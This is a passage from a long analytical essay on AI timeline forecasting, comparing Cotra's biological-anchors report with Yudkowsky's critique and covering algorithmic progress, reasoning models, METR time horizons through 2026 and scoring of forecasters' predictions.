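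These figures are uncertain. The group's largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. The total saving would be 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller than the group measured, and about 36,000-fold if it were a quarter larger. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The 3,360-fold total is less than a sixth of the estimate by Ho's team, and better training data may explain some of the difference.

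If the main result holds, most of what researchers have measured as yearly algorithmic progress came from one idea in 2017, the transformer, whose advantage grew as developers used more compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. The group illustrates this with increasingly large transformers that also use mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of the network works on each token. These models seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the second comparison shows no yearly progress. The apparent growth in the first comparison requires no new inventions during those years.

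This also supports Shulman's side, since growth in compute produced most of the measured saving once researchers had the transformer. If compute had doubled each year instead of growing about fourfold, the apparent saving would have been about 30 per cent rather than 63. A forecaster who expects growth in compute to slow should therefore expect measured algorithmic progress to slow too. Cotra, Davidson and Alexander all multiplied separate rates for compute and algorithms, which misses this connection.

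The result also casts doubt on Alexander's correction. Cotra defined her requirement in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the transformer, so the savings from replacing the LSTM with the transformer couldn't reduce it further. Of the savings the group found, only the Chinchilla rule and some of the smaller improvements came after 2020, and together they reduced the compute needed by at most about tenfold by 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year, which is above Cotra's rate but below the threefold rate Alexander used.

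The date hardly changes, though. If algorithms improve twofold each year and actual compute grows fivefold, effective compute still grows tenfold, and the gap of 10^12 still takes 12 years to close. *The Price of Progress* and MIRI's analysis also found rapid savings among recent models, which the change from LSTM to transformer can't explain. Reasoning models, which compute for longer before answering, account for part of the later progress. Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI estimated that their benefit is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

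In 2021 Yudkowsky named mixture-of-experts as the kind of modest new technique that could make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, though he didn't expect it to succeed. Many leading models now use it. But the twofold saving in compute it offers is equivalent to only about two or three years' progress at the slow rate Cotra assumed, so her framework could easily account for it.

Some useful ideas save little or no compute, so a measure of compute savings mostly misses them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that certain changes to transformers save little compute but make training less likely to fail. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, makes it far more useful without making its original training more efficient.

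### Chess and Go

The chess comparison that Christiano cited against Yudkowsky follows the same pattern over a longer period. Software counted for far more at the 2015 level of play than at the 1995 level. The comparison came from the researcher Hippke, who compared Fritz, the 1995 champion, with modern programs on different amounts of hardware. Christiano chose Stockfish 8, from 2016, as the modern program because it didn't yet use a neural network, which would have needed a great deal of compute to develop.

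Better software cut the compute needed to play at Fritz's level 50-fold over the 21 years between the two programs, compared with a gain of more than 1,000-fold from hardware. The software saving works out to only about 1.2-fold a year, slower than even Cotra's forecast for AI. A forecaster who had measured software progress by the compute saved in reaching the 1995 level of play would have concluded that chess programmers were contributing very little.

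Shulman argued that new algorithms don't work well on old machines, and took this as evidence that much software work consists of adapting to new hardware. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, answered that modern Stockfish beats old programs even on the same hardware, unless the computers are too old to have enough memory to load it. Both points are reasonable, and they show why it's hard to divide the credit between software and hardware, since the extra strength comes from a program and a machine that suit each other.

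For Go, a rough calculation favours Yudkowsky. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching one move deeper takes about 16 times more compute, the square root of 250. So 16 times AlphaGo's compute would have let an older search program look only about one move further ahead, which is nowhere near enough to play like a professional. This isn't a complete test, because programmers in 2006 were starting to use better methods that sampled random games. But even these methods didn't produce a program of professional strength in the decade before AlphaGo.

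### How much an idea is worth

The evidence supports the compute forecasters' practice of counting new ideas as savings in compute, if the older method keeps improving and someone has measured both methods. The LSTM met these conditions, but Go programs based on alpha-beta search didn't. Kosoy and Xu had disagreed about whether one curve could relate compute to performance for different algorithms. The LSTM study suggests that each architecture has its own curve, and that the distance between the curves depends on where one measures it.

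The insight theorists are right that nobody could have predicted the saving from a trend. In a small experiment, the transformer looks like a useful improvement of less than tenfold, and its full advantage appears only when researchers use a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers could reject them too early. A more accurate yearly rate wouldn't solve this problem, because forecasters estimate the rate from ideas that researchers have already found.

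The transformer's value can also be expressed as the delay developers would have faced without it. If their compute grew fivefold a year, they would need less than three years to make up a 77-fold disadvantage and less than four to make up a 352-fold one. These delays seem short for the most important idea in recent AI, partly because they are calculated from FLOP alone. A FLOP count doesn't reflect that an LSTM has to process a passage in order, which makes its training much harder to divide among thousands of chips.

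The estimated delay also assumes that companies would have kept paying for more compute. GPT-4 cost tens of millions of dollars to train. If the curves hold over such a very long extrapolation, an LSTM would have needed several thousand times more compute to match it, which would have cost more than $100 billion. No company would have spent that in 2023, and without models like GPT-4 to show investors, AI companies would have had much more trouble raising money for fivefold growth.

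## Whether scaling ran out, and whether a new method replaced it

Developers kept paying for larger transformers because performance kept improving with size, and in 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that the improvement would soon stop. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he imagined somebody enlarging "the exact GPT architecture" until it matched the brain-sized network in Cotra's report, and training it with the gradient descent techniques of the day. He suspected that its loss would level off not far below GPT-3's, so that it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen months later, so he was using the name to mean a modest improvement on GPT-3.

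He also expected researchers to change the method. He gave mixture-of-experts as an example but didn't expect it to succeed. He explained that if he had, he wouldn't have drawn attention to it, because he didn't want to bring AGI closer. He was much more confident that some new technique would catch on, especially if AGI took until 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called something "not too far off" the GPT design a strong contender.

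### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a hundred times GPT-3's compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by their task time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates this by timing human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and fitting a curve to each model's results. GPT-3's horizon is about 9 seconds and GPT-4's about 5 minutes. The real GPT-4 was therefore a much larger step than Yudkowsky's use of the name suggested.

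The next step up in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, went less well. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about ten times as much pre-training as GPT-4. The run needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so engineers spread it over several, according to a set of notes titled *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, its standard model. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI stopped selling it to software developers in July 2025.

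*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests the common conclusion that scaling was over. It uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta had little time to improve its algorithms between them, so differences in their scores come mainly from compute. GPT-4.5 does about as well as the trend in these scores predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better.

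The power law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers also predicts a modest gain. With their exponent of 0.093, ten times more compute removes only about a fifth of the loss that better training can remove. GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed people because they expected an improvement as large as GPT-4's, which had taken a hundredfold increase in compute. This is good evidence that pre-training hadn't levelled off by 2025, but that each further gain now required a very large increase in compute.

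Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess in its strict form. The network he imagined had 3 × 10^14 parameters, a few hundred times as many as today's trillion-parameter models. Even the lowest of Cotra's three estimates of the compute needed to train such a network, 10^31 FLOP, is 20,000 times what xAI used for Grok 4. Developers also now train models on human feedback and checkable problems after pre-training, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture and size secret. So no public experiment shows how an unmodified GPT behaves at much larger scale, and developers have little reason to pay for one now that they have cheaper ways to improve their models.

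### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary transformer uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Google published a model of this kind with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, nearly a year before Yudkowsky's essay. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

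Yudkowsky was wrong about both the technique's prospects and how it would develop. He imagined engineers training slices of a brain separately, with fewer examples. Instead, gradient descent trains the router and all the experts together, on trillions of tokens.

Mixture-of-experts does illustrate another of his warnings, that the inputs to Cotra's forecast might describe properties the eventual design didn't have. Cotra assumed that a network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each input, and performs about two operations for each one it uses. That averages out to 0.11 across all its parameters, well below her range. However, the technique only halves the compute needed, which hardly affects her forecast.

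### How reasoning models use compute

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Such a model writes out its working at length before it answers. To train one, developers give a pre-trained network problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The network tries each problem many times. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make the working that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model usually does better when it can write more before answering.

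DeepSeek published the clearest demonstration in January 2025. It trained the pre-trained version of V3 further with reinforcement learning alone, producing a model called R1-Zero. During this stage, the share of problems the model solved in a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 16 per cent to more than 70. The stage took about 4 per cent of the chip time used to train V3.

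Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how cheap gains like this changed developers' budgets. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, meaning everything they do to the model afterwards. With the new methods, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training one. In Epoch AI's example, reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million, while spending $2 million on post-training in both cases. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

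Epoch AI thinks this is why GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Perhaps 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

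Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its usual hundredfold increase in compute between generations. OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 instead, but experiments on a model that large are slow and expensive, and the company was short of good training problems. It was also losing to Anthropic on coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

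Although the training run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A forecaster who tracks only the largest training run misses most of this spending.

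Inference became more expensive too. If a network that could answer in 200 tokens first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer costs about fifty times as much. Mixture-of-experts makes this more affordable by reducing the cost of each token. Chips with faster memory and connections also help, though FLOP/s doesn't measure those improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

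Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly only because they started with so little. If post-training starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites, it catches up in eight months. After that, another tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole training run more than fivefold. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

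### A kink or a new paradigm?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts only two kinks in AI's trends. Training runs began growing faster after 2010, which Cotra had already taken into account, and time horizons began growing faster from about 2024, which Alexander attributes to reasoning models. He doesn't think the second change amounts to the "paradigm-busting insight" he thought Yudkowsky was predicting, the kind that made aeroplanes possible in 1920 but not in 1900.

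One critic replied that this was the kind of thing Yudkowsky had been talking about. GPT-5 needed less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, while earlier generations had needed a hundred times their predecessor's. The critic admitted that reasoning models didn't feel like as big a break as the transformer, but thought they had changed how performance scales with compute, a relationship Cotra's forecast depended on. A commenter answered that extra inference matters little compared with pre-training, which had already grown by many orders of magnitude and could grow further, whereas a model that reasons for long enough costs more than a human worker.

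The commenter is right that inference alone can't sustain progress for long, but the new training did more than let models write for longer. However much GPT-4o writes, it gets no further than tasks that take a person about ten minutes, while GPT-5 can do tasks that take more than two hours. No affordable amount of extra inference would have made GPT-4o match GPT-5. By this measure, reasoning models resemble the Go programs that succeeded where alpha-beta search had failed, so the critic is partly right. But nobody knows how far GPT-4o's successors would have got with a thousand times more pre-training and no reinforcement learning.

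Both sides judge whether reasoning models are a new paradigm by how much the models improved results. If the models had failed, nobody would have called them a new paradigm. A fairer test would use only a description of the method, so that someone in 2021 could have applied the test without knowing how well the method would work.

Yudkowsky's essay provides most of a test for whether a method is a new paradigm. He described past paradigms by the way AI "eats computing power". Programmers first wrote chess programs that searched for moves, then fitted statistical methods to large datasets without a huge training phase, and later trained enormous networks by gradient descent. Each shift changed how programs acquired their abilities, so we can call a method a new paradigm if it changes the main way a system acquires its abilities. A change in where developers use compute isn't enough. AlphaGo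 already used a great deal of compute to search during play and learned partly by reinforcement learning, yet Yudkowsky treated it as deep learning in 2021.

| Change | Main source of ability | Where compute goes | New paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning replaces earlier statistical methods | Now gradient descent on large networks | Much more to training | Yes |
| Transformers replace LSTMs | Same | Same | No |
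| Mixture-of-experts | Same | Same, with less per token | No |
| Reasoning models | Same | More to post-training and inference | No |

Reasoning models fail the test fairly clearly, since they start from a GPT-style network and gradient descent adjusts that network's weights. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's report, which describes a different paradigm as one that "can't be usefully considered a descendant of modern machine learning". Reasoning models would fail that standard too.

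Yudkowsky mentioned designs that might pass. In 1999 he expected an AGI to learn while thinking, with no separate training phase. He also suggested that the first AGI might have an important part that isn't a neural network. A system that permanently learned a new job by doing it, as people do, would pass if it got most of its abilities that way.

The test supports Alexander on the label, but he was wrong to say Cotra's model didn't measure reasoning, because her training horizon covers it. In pre-training a model gets feedback on every token, while a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, before it receives a reward. At the 2.5 words a second she used for human speech, that is 50 minutes, within her medium range. R1-Zero also supports her suggestion that skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, because nearly all its compute went into predicting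 the next token.

Yudkowsky thought smaller changes would upset Cotra's forecast. He wrote that even a small shift within deep learning would do so if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Reasoning methods easily meet that condition if the tenfold estimate is about right. But in a model where effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a single tenfold saving brings the date forward by less than two and a half years. Cotra's forecast could still be useful after several changes of that size.

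### Capabilities up to December 2026

METR's time horizons show no sign that progress stopped after GPT-4.5. Until 2024 they doubled about every seven months, which is roughly threefold growth a year. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated their growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute.

Growth sped up without a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, a pace he considered only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

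Six months later, progress was instead faster than expected. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The tests had too few long tasks to distinguish between the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

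*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gave new results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would match the top of the range Cotra had thought likely in January.

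The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

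The kink that Alexander saw in 2024 may partly result from how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was at the lower end of this range, so even a small improvement could multiply its successors' horizons several times. This effect can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, when the best models' horizons were already past 30 minutes.

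AI systems also began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs settle a problem open since the late 1970s, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Pre-training alone may have a limit, but the systems developers have built on it are far more capable than GPT-4.

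Outsiders know little about how these systems work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. A laboratory could therefore have adopted a new method without anyone outside knowing. The best public evidence comes from models with published designs, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts transformers trained further with reinforcement learning.

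The models' weaknesses are consistent with that training method. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

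AI models also have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives those figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Some difference is likely because METR designed most of its original tasks to be self-contained, while real tasks often depend on background knowledge and have no clear measure of success.

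A forecaster who expects the current methods to reach AGI has to assume that these weaknesses will shrink too. Some evidence suggests they are shrinking. By November 2026, METR's staff rated the evaluation designs produced by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline above their bar, though still not good enough to use. A year earlier, they had rated every model's designs clearly below that bar.

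## How close each side's dates were

Most of the dates forecast for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can yet rank the forecasters by accuracy. The dates also refer to different events. Moravec and Kurzweil described what machines would be able to do, Yudkowsky's most exact date is for the end of the world, and Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative model.

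| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date | Event | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1978 | About 1988 | Machines that think as well as people begin to appear, if software keeps pace | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2038 | "Robots with human intelligence will be common" | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | The technology to create superhuman intelligence exists | Missed |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2040 | Human-level machines | Open |
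| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Depends on the rules |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | A seed AI improves itself beyond human intelligence | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | The Singularity | Open |
| Legg | 2009 | 2028 (mean) | Human-level AGI | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2017 | Before 2030 (even-odds bet) | AI ends the world | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052, rounded to 2050 (median) | Somebody can afford to train a transformative model | Open |
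| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 (median) | Transformative AI | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | Well before 2050 (implied median) | AGI | Open |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 (median) | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | Open |
| Cotra | 2026 | Mid-2032 (median) | AI matters more than people in producing AI | Open |

All three missed dates were too early. This is weak evidence about whether forecasters in general expect AI too soon, because nobody can show that a date was too late until AGI arrives.

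### Events still undecided

Transformative AI has not arrived by Cotra's economic definition, because world economic growth is nowhere near 20 per cent a year. There is some room for argument, because the definition assumes that businesses use the AI wherever it is profitable, and a system might be good enough before they adopt it. Even at 20 per cent a year, the world economy would take nearly four years to double, so economists might not be able to confirm the arrival date until years later.

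Whether Kurzweil's forecast has come true depends on how strict the Turing test has to be. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character. The judges took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. But Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which runs until the end of 2029, uses a much harder version with two-hour interviews.

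Moravec's robots are further off. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra said that companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these weren't very useful yet. Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. Even at the low end of that range, somebody would have to build the prototype by 2028 for Moravec's robots to be common by 2038. Cotra thought the robots lacked good brains more than good bodies, which would make the deadline easier to meet.

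The automation of AI research may come much sooner. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if overall progress is twice as fast while training compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discoveries without more compute takes nine times as much labour.

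Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guessed that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported. She wrote that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

Several forecasters changed their dates after reading the assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researcher systems than the world's best human team. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given AI less than a 4 per cent chance of speeding up progress this much by November. Davidson, whose model had once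 given 2043, also moved strongly towards earlier dates in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the assessment is evidence only about AI research. AI might automate AI research and still lack the data to master other fields. He also thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check this because of Anthropic's redactions.

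These new dates are also forecasts. Using them to show that Cotra was wrong in 2020 means judging one guess by another, though the newer guess draws on far more evidence.

### How Cotra's date moved

In 2022 Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. These dates were earlier than her 2020 ones, mainly because she had set a lower threshold for what a transformative model must do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the automated researchers would soon build systems that could do the rest. She had also decided that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which removed her strongest reason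 for expecting long training horizons.

Some readers thought the new probabilities fell too sharply, from an implied 3.75 per cent a year from 2036 to 2040 to only 1 per cent a year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on AI was growing faster than companies could sustain, so the yearly chance should be highest during the boom and fall once spending slowed. These readers agreed that growth would slow eventually, but saw no reason to be so sure it would happen around 2040.

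By 2026 she was using more precise milestones based on parity, which AI reaches in a field when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the spring of 2026, gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which includes the mines, power stations and chip factories that AI depends on. In the debate with Lee, she said that AI able to maintain and expand itself without any people was more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median was fifty years.

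In January, Cotra also gave a 10 per cent chance that developers would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She counted research as fully automated if firing every technical employee would slow progress by no more than 25 per cent. Other forecasters told her the estimate seemed high. By March, she thought it was about right, because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out full automation that soon.

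Parity in AI production is probably the closest of these milestones to her original target. If we treat the two as the same event, her expected wait was 30 years in 2020, 18 in 2022 and 6 in 2026, so her forecasts no longer follow Platt's law and have moved in the direction Yudkowsky said they should. But she changed the definition as well as the date, so the shift from 2050 to 2032 overstates how much she corrected the original forecast.

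### What Yudkowsky committed himself to

In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at the start, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the world ended. If the world still exists on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet is fairly weak evidence of what Yudkowsky expected. At face value, it implies at least a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within thirteen years. But it also works as a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so someone happy to borrow at that rate could have taken it while believing the chance was zero.

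In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky guessed that scaling it up wouldn't be enough to produce AGI and that AGI would take "*surprisingly* long from here". He added that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Someone later calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. If "a fair chance" means about even odds, his median for human extinction was late 2028. A reader who saw only "surprisingly long" could easily have thought he meant decades.

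The same person guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast implied a median of about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy. On these readings, Yudkowsky's date will have been closer than Cotra's if such AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint between 2028 and 2056.

### Scoring a distribution

Unlike distance from the median, a logarithmic score reflects how confident a forecaster was. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, each halving of that probability lowers the score by one point. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

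Cotra's model gave a probability of 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. Spread evenly within each period, that is 0.91 per cent a year from 2021 to 2031 and 1.90 per cent a year from 2032 to 2052. A hypothetical rival who in 2020 gave 50 per cent by 2031 and 75 per cent by 2052 would have yearly probabilities of 4.55 and 1.19 per cent over the same periods.

| Year of arrival | Cotra's probability | Rival's probability | Cotra's score | Rival's score |
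|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.91% | 4.55% | −6.8 | −4.5 |
| 2045 | 1.90% | 1.19% | −5.7 | −6.4 |

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the rival forecast beats Cotra's by 2.3 points because it gave that year five times the probability. If it arrives in 2045, Cotra's forecast wins by 0.7 points. The ranking changes at the start of 2032 only because both distributions have a step there, and with smoother curves it would change at a different date.

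Cotra's actual curve rises from 5.2 per cent by 2028 to 9.1 per cent by 2031. That gives about 1.3 per cent for 2030 alone and reduces the rival's lead to 1.8 points. But her model estimates when someone can afford the training run, and allowing a few years to build the system would lower her probability for 2030 again.

Someone who refuses to give a distribution can't be scored, and so can't lose, unless a judge chooses a distribution for them. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years shows how much the score depends on that choice. Spreading it over a logarithmic scale from 1987 and removing the years up to 2020 gives 0.86 per cent for 2030 and 0.63 per cent for 2045. McCarthy would then be less than a tenth of a point behind Cotra for an arrival in 2030, although he had said almost nothing about the date, and 1.6 points behind for 2045. Spreading his range evenly over the years instead gives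 each year only 0.21 per cent, which puts him two points behind for 2030 and three for 2045.

Yudkowsky implied that his median was well before 2050, which commits him only to a probability above 50 per cent by that year. Cotra's rounded forecast was 50 per cent. With a probability of 80 per cent, he would gain 0.7 points on her if AGI arrived by 2050 and lose 1.3 if it didn't. But he never gave a figure, so nobody can fairly score him this way.

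Refusing to give a number can still be the right decision. One participant in the later arguments over Cotra's report had been asked in 2015 to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the participant reported that spread and supplied a flowchart of possible outcomes and how to respond to each. Similar advice could help someone plan for AGI, but it wouldn't help decide who had forecast best.

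### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano gave an 8 per cent probability, and Yudkowsky 16 per cent, that by 2025 an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached the standard by solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky therefore beat Christiano by one point. If no system had reached gold, Christiano would have won by about 0.13 points. The result is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement, since both men thought the event unlikely. Anyone who had considered their views equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. The outcome also provides little evidence about biological anchors. Although Christiano had advised Cotra on her report, he and Yudkowsky were arguing about how smoothly AI would improve.

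Yudkowsky later said superforecasters had given the event only a 1 per cent chance. Someone checked and found that 2025 was the fifth percentile of their forecast, so they had given it at least 5 per cent. Their forecast was still less accurate than either man's.

### The retrospectives

In December 2025 Yudkowsky called his 2021 critique "clearly correct in retrospect". He summarized it as telling Cotra that her premises were false and her dates were too late.

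Others in the discussion were less sure. The one who had worked out the kindergarten date argued that Yudkowsky's own hints might prove too early, as might the dates of several prominent forecasters, including those in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. If so, Cotra would deserve some credit for resisting them. Yudkowsky replied that he disliked trading dates, and that the title *AI 2027* had sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Cotra has now moved much closer to those early dates herself, which reduces the credit she can claim.

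Her defenders' stronger argument was that the alternatives at the time were worse. Her forecast of training costs had been far better than the superforecasters'. Many people interested in AI safety had expected AGI even later than she did, so the report probably moved their estimates in the right direction. Open Philanthropy's staff also kept working on the problem. An engineer on Davidson's model said that its basic version existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so the model's median of 2043 wasn't simply a reaction to ChatGPT.

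In 2026 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gave Cotra's framework most of the credit and blamed its error on one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander conceded that she had given less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. But he was impressed that correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. Cotra's own revision in 2022 doesn't fit this explanation very well, since she brought her date forward by a decade mainly by relaxing her definition of transformative AI.

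Alexander also judged Yudkowsky's reasoning "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050, and Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly. The prediction was fairly safe, since it would fail only if deep learning were slow and nothing better replaced it by 2050. Quick success for deep learning was the outcome Yudkowsky had thought less likely, because he suspected that GPT-style networks would soon stop improving.

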